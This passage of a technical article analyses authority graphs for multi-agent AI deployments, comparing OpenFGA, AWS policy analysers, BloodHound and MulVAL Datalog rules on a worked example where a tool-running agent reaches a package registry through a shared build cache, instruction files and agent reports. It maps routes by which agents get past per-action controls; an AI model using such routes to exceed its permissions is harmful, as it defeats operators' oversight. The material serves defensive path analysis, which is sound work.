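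OpenFGA also has no information about what an outside service permits. Developers don't control services such as Slack and GitHub, so OpenFGA advises them to model permissions for those services around the agent's tools. A tool that logs in with its maker's credential would look the same as one that uses the caller's, unless somebody modelled the difference. OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* suggests a relation for this purpose, `can_act_on_behalf_of`, which makes a delegation explicit and easy to revoke.

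A modeller can use the same language to describe influence. The following model is an untested sketch in OpenFGA's syntax:

```
type node
  relations
    define directed_by: [node, gate]
    define reached_by: directed_by or reached_by from directed_by

type gate
  relations
    define change: [node]
    define approval: [node]
    define reached_by: reached_by from change and reached_by from approval
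```

Each plain edge from x to y becomes a tuple recording that x directs y. M is a gate, with B as its change and L as its approval. A list-objects query for the nodes that T reaches should then return nine nodes, including P but not T itself. Without the tuple from T's shell to the cache, the query should return only I, HT, Ki and L.

This model applies {B and L} → M during the query, so it needs no extra edges from O or Z. In that respect, OpenFGA fits the worked deployment better than BloodHound. But someone still has to supply the tuples. OpenFGA's guide describes creating a task's tuples only when the task starts, so before release the modeller would need a typical set for each kind of task.

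### What cloud policy analysers compute

Cloud policies are hard to read because several kinds apply to the same request. In AWS, Amazon's cloud service, a policy on an identity may allow something that a policy on the resource, the account or the organization forbids. AWS IAM Access Analyzer analyzes these policies and reports, for example, which resources somebody outside the account can use. It can also check a proposed policy before it takes effect.

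Principal Mapper, or PMapper, is an open-source tool that draws a graph of the users and roles in AWS accounts. An edge from one to another means that the first can act as the second, for example by assuming a role directly or by starting a program that runs under it. The graph shows who can perform an operation, whether by direct permission or through a chain of roles.

Kohler gives an example of such a chain for BloodHound's own AWS extension, which covers more than 20 kinds of resource and over 150 relationships. An automated job in a development account can't administer production, but it can change the code of a cloud function that runs under a more privileged role:

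```
development job --> function's code --> function's role
    --> deployment role in another account --> production
```

Changing the function's code is a write-run connection, like saving a file in T's cache. An AWS analyser can find this connection because AWS settings record both who can change the code and which role runs it. The analyser would miss T's path because the cache and the release agent are outside AWS.

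Moving everything into AWS would help only partly. If the instruction file F were in AWS storage, the policies would show who could edit it and that R could read it, but not that R follows its instructions, so the edge F → R would still be missing.

### Rules that a logic-based attack graph would need

MulVAL finds attack paths by applying Datalog rules to facts about machines, their network connections and known software flaws. A simplified rule in its style is:

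```
runs_code(Attacker, Host) :-
    can_connect(Attacker, Host, Port),
    listens(Program, Host, Port),
    has_flaw(Program).
```

All three conditions must hold before the attacker can run code on the host. A condition can be the result of another rule. For example, running code on one machine may let the attacker connect to the next. The conjunction in the example deployment needs this kind of rule.

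MulVAL's usual facts don't describe agents, so a team would have to write rules such as these:

```
reach(X, A) :- reach(X, F), follows(A, F).
reach(X, J) :- reach(X, C), runs_files_from(J, C).
reach(X, K) :- reach(X, T), logs_in_with(T, K).
reach(X, S) :- reach(X, O), can_start(O, S).
reach(X, O) :- reach(X, S), acts_on_report(O, S).
reach(X, M) :- reach(X, B), reach(X, L), accepts(M, B, L).
```

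They cover, in order, instruction files and memory, caches, tool logins, spawned agents, reports to an orchestrator, and approvals. The team also needs rules for what each credential can do. Writing the rules takes much less time than finding out which files each agent follows and whose reports it acts on.

### Comparison

The judgements below are based on the tools' design and documentation, applied by hand to the worked deployment. None is based on a published test on an agent deployment.

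| Need | BloodHound | OpenFGA | AWS policy analysers | MulVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom nodes and edges | Yes, with a schema | Yes | No | Yes, as facts and rules |
| Identity changes | Yes, where a collector records them | Only if somebody models them | Yes, within AWS | With added rules |
| Shared resources | With custom edges | With custom relations | Some, within AWS | With added rules |
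| Conjunctive rules | Calculated before the path search | Applied during the query | Within policies | Applied during the search |
| Limited delegation | By splitting nodes | Yes | Yes, for AWS operations | With added rules |
| Spawned agents | One summary node per template | A new task for each subagent | No | One summary node per template |
| Input before release | Settings that already exist | The model, but not each task's tuples | Existing and proposed policies | Any facts the team can supply |
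| T reaches P through the cache | With custom edges | With the sketched model | No | With added rules |
| T and C together reach P without R's cache | With one calculated edge | With the sketched model | No | With added rules |

### A combined pipeline

Since BloodHound has the most useful collectors and Datalog handles the conjunctions most simply, a team could use both:

```
agent code, settings, workflow files, collectors
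                     |
                     v
          one list of nodes and facts
                     |
                     v
          agent rules --> closure
                     |
                     +--> paths to examine in BloodHound
                     +--> actions that need a run-time check
```

AgentFlow could supply the graph's agents and tools for Python programs in the frameworks it covers. BloodHound's GitHub extension could supply branches and some links to the cloud. SpecterOps lists an edge from a repository to the cloud identities that the repository can assume, and another that shows who can exploit an unsafe workflow to run code with the workflow's secrets. The team would still have to add the cache, the instruction files and the reports between agents.

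The sources must use the same identifier for the same thing, or the graph will be missing paths. Suppose T's workflow yields a node called "cache" and R's yields one called "build-cache" for the same cache. The graph has an edge from T's shell to "cache" and an edge from "build-cache" to R, but no path between the two nodes. The search then wrongly finds no path from T to P, as it would if an engineer had separated the caches.

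Matching on a name that two things share causes the opposite error. If two projects each have a variable called `REPO_TOKEN`, merging the variables makes the graph wrongly show each project's agents as having the other's token. SpecterOps advises against using usernames, email addresses or hostnames as identifiers for this reason. Robbins adds that an identifier should be static and predictable, since a random one would make the same node look new after every scan.

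| Where two sources meet | What to match on | What not to match on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent settings and secret store | The secret's full path, including the environment | The variable's name |
| Secret store and code-hosting service | The service's own identifier for the token | The token's label |
| Agent platform and Entra | The identity's object identifier | The agent's display name |
| Repository and AWS | The role's full resource name | The role's short name |
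| Workflow files that share a cache | The repository and the branch whose cache they use | The job's name |
| Repository and the agents that load a file | Repository, branch and file path | The file's name |

When two systems identify the same thing differently, the graph needs an explicit edge between the two identifiers. In an example from NetSPI's *ADPathFinder*, a tool that searches BloodHound data from several collectors, a path runs from a Windows network user through that user's separate database login to control of the system that manages the company's computers. Without the edge between the user and the login, the search would have found two unconnected fragments.

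### Why not check every action at run time?

A different approach is to let agents start work and check each action as it happens. Silverlock proposed such a design for Cloudflare, a network and security company, in *The Agent Access Model* (August 2026). It authorizes each action separately, based on which agent is acting, what its task is, and which protected resources the task has already used.

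In his example, an agent compares a payment company's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary to a finance channel. When the agent requests ledger data, the system closes the agent's connections to the payment company and vendor support but leaves the finance channel open. The software that carries out the agent's tool calls releases the data only after every control has confirmed the new limits.

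This design suggests an objection to authority graphs. A closure would show the agent reaching both the ledgers and the payment company, a possible leak that the run-time controls prevent. A graph also goes out of date when somebody changes a setting, while a run-time check can use the current settings. If every action gets such a check, the graph may seem unnecessary.

Each step on T's path can pass its own check. T is allowed to run commands and save files in the cache, and R is allowed to restore those files and publish a package. The two agents work on separate tasks, so a restriction on T's task doesn't automatically apply to R's.

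Silverlock's design partly addresses this. It requires the system to examine restored memory and other inputs before a task begins, and to restrict or refuse a task whose inputs nobody has classified. This would protect the registry if somebody had listed the cache as one of R's inputs, but a cache is easy to overlook, as Cline's was. A graph made before release can show that the cache belongs on the list.

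The design also requires someone to decide in advance the most each task may ever do and which events trigger restrictions, and to make sure agents can't bypass the controls. Silverlock also proposes reserving human approval for exceptional decisions, because people who must approve every step start approving without thinking. The closure can help identify those decisions, since an action from which no protected resource is reachable probably doesn't need approval.

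In the worked deployment, every route to the registry ends with R → Q → Kp → P, so a single check on publishing covers every path from T, C and O. The check has to examine what R is about to publish, for example by confirming that every file in the build came from a reviewed change. Checking only whether R may publish isn't enough, because R already has that permission.

If V stands for that confirmation, the rule R → Q becomes:

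{R and V} → Q

With the original cache still in place, T now reaches seven nodes, not including P, as long as T can't supply V. But T and C together can still publish if the check accepts the approval label as proof of review.
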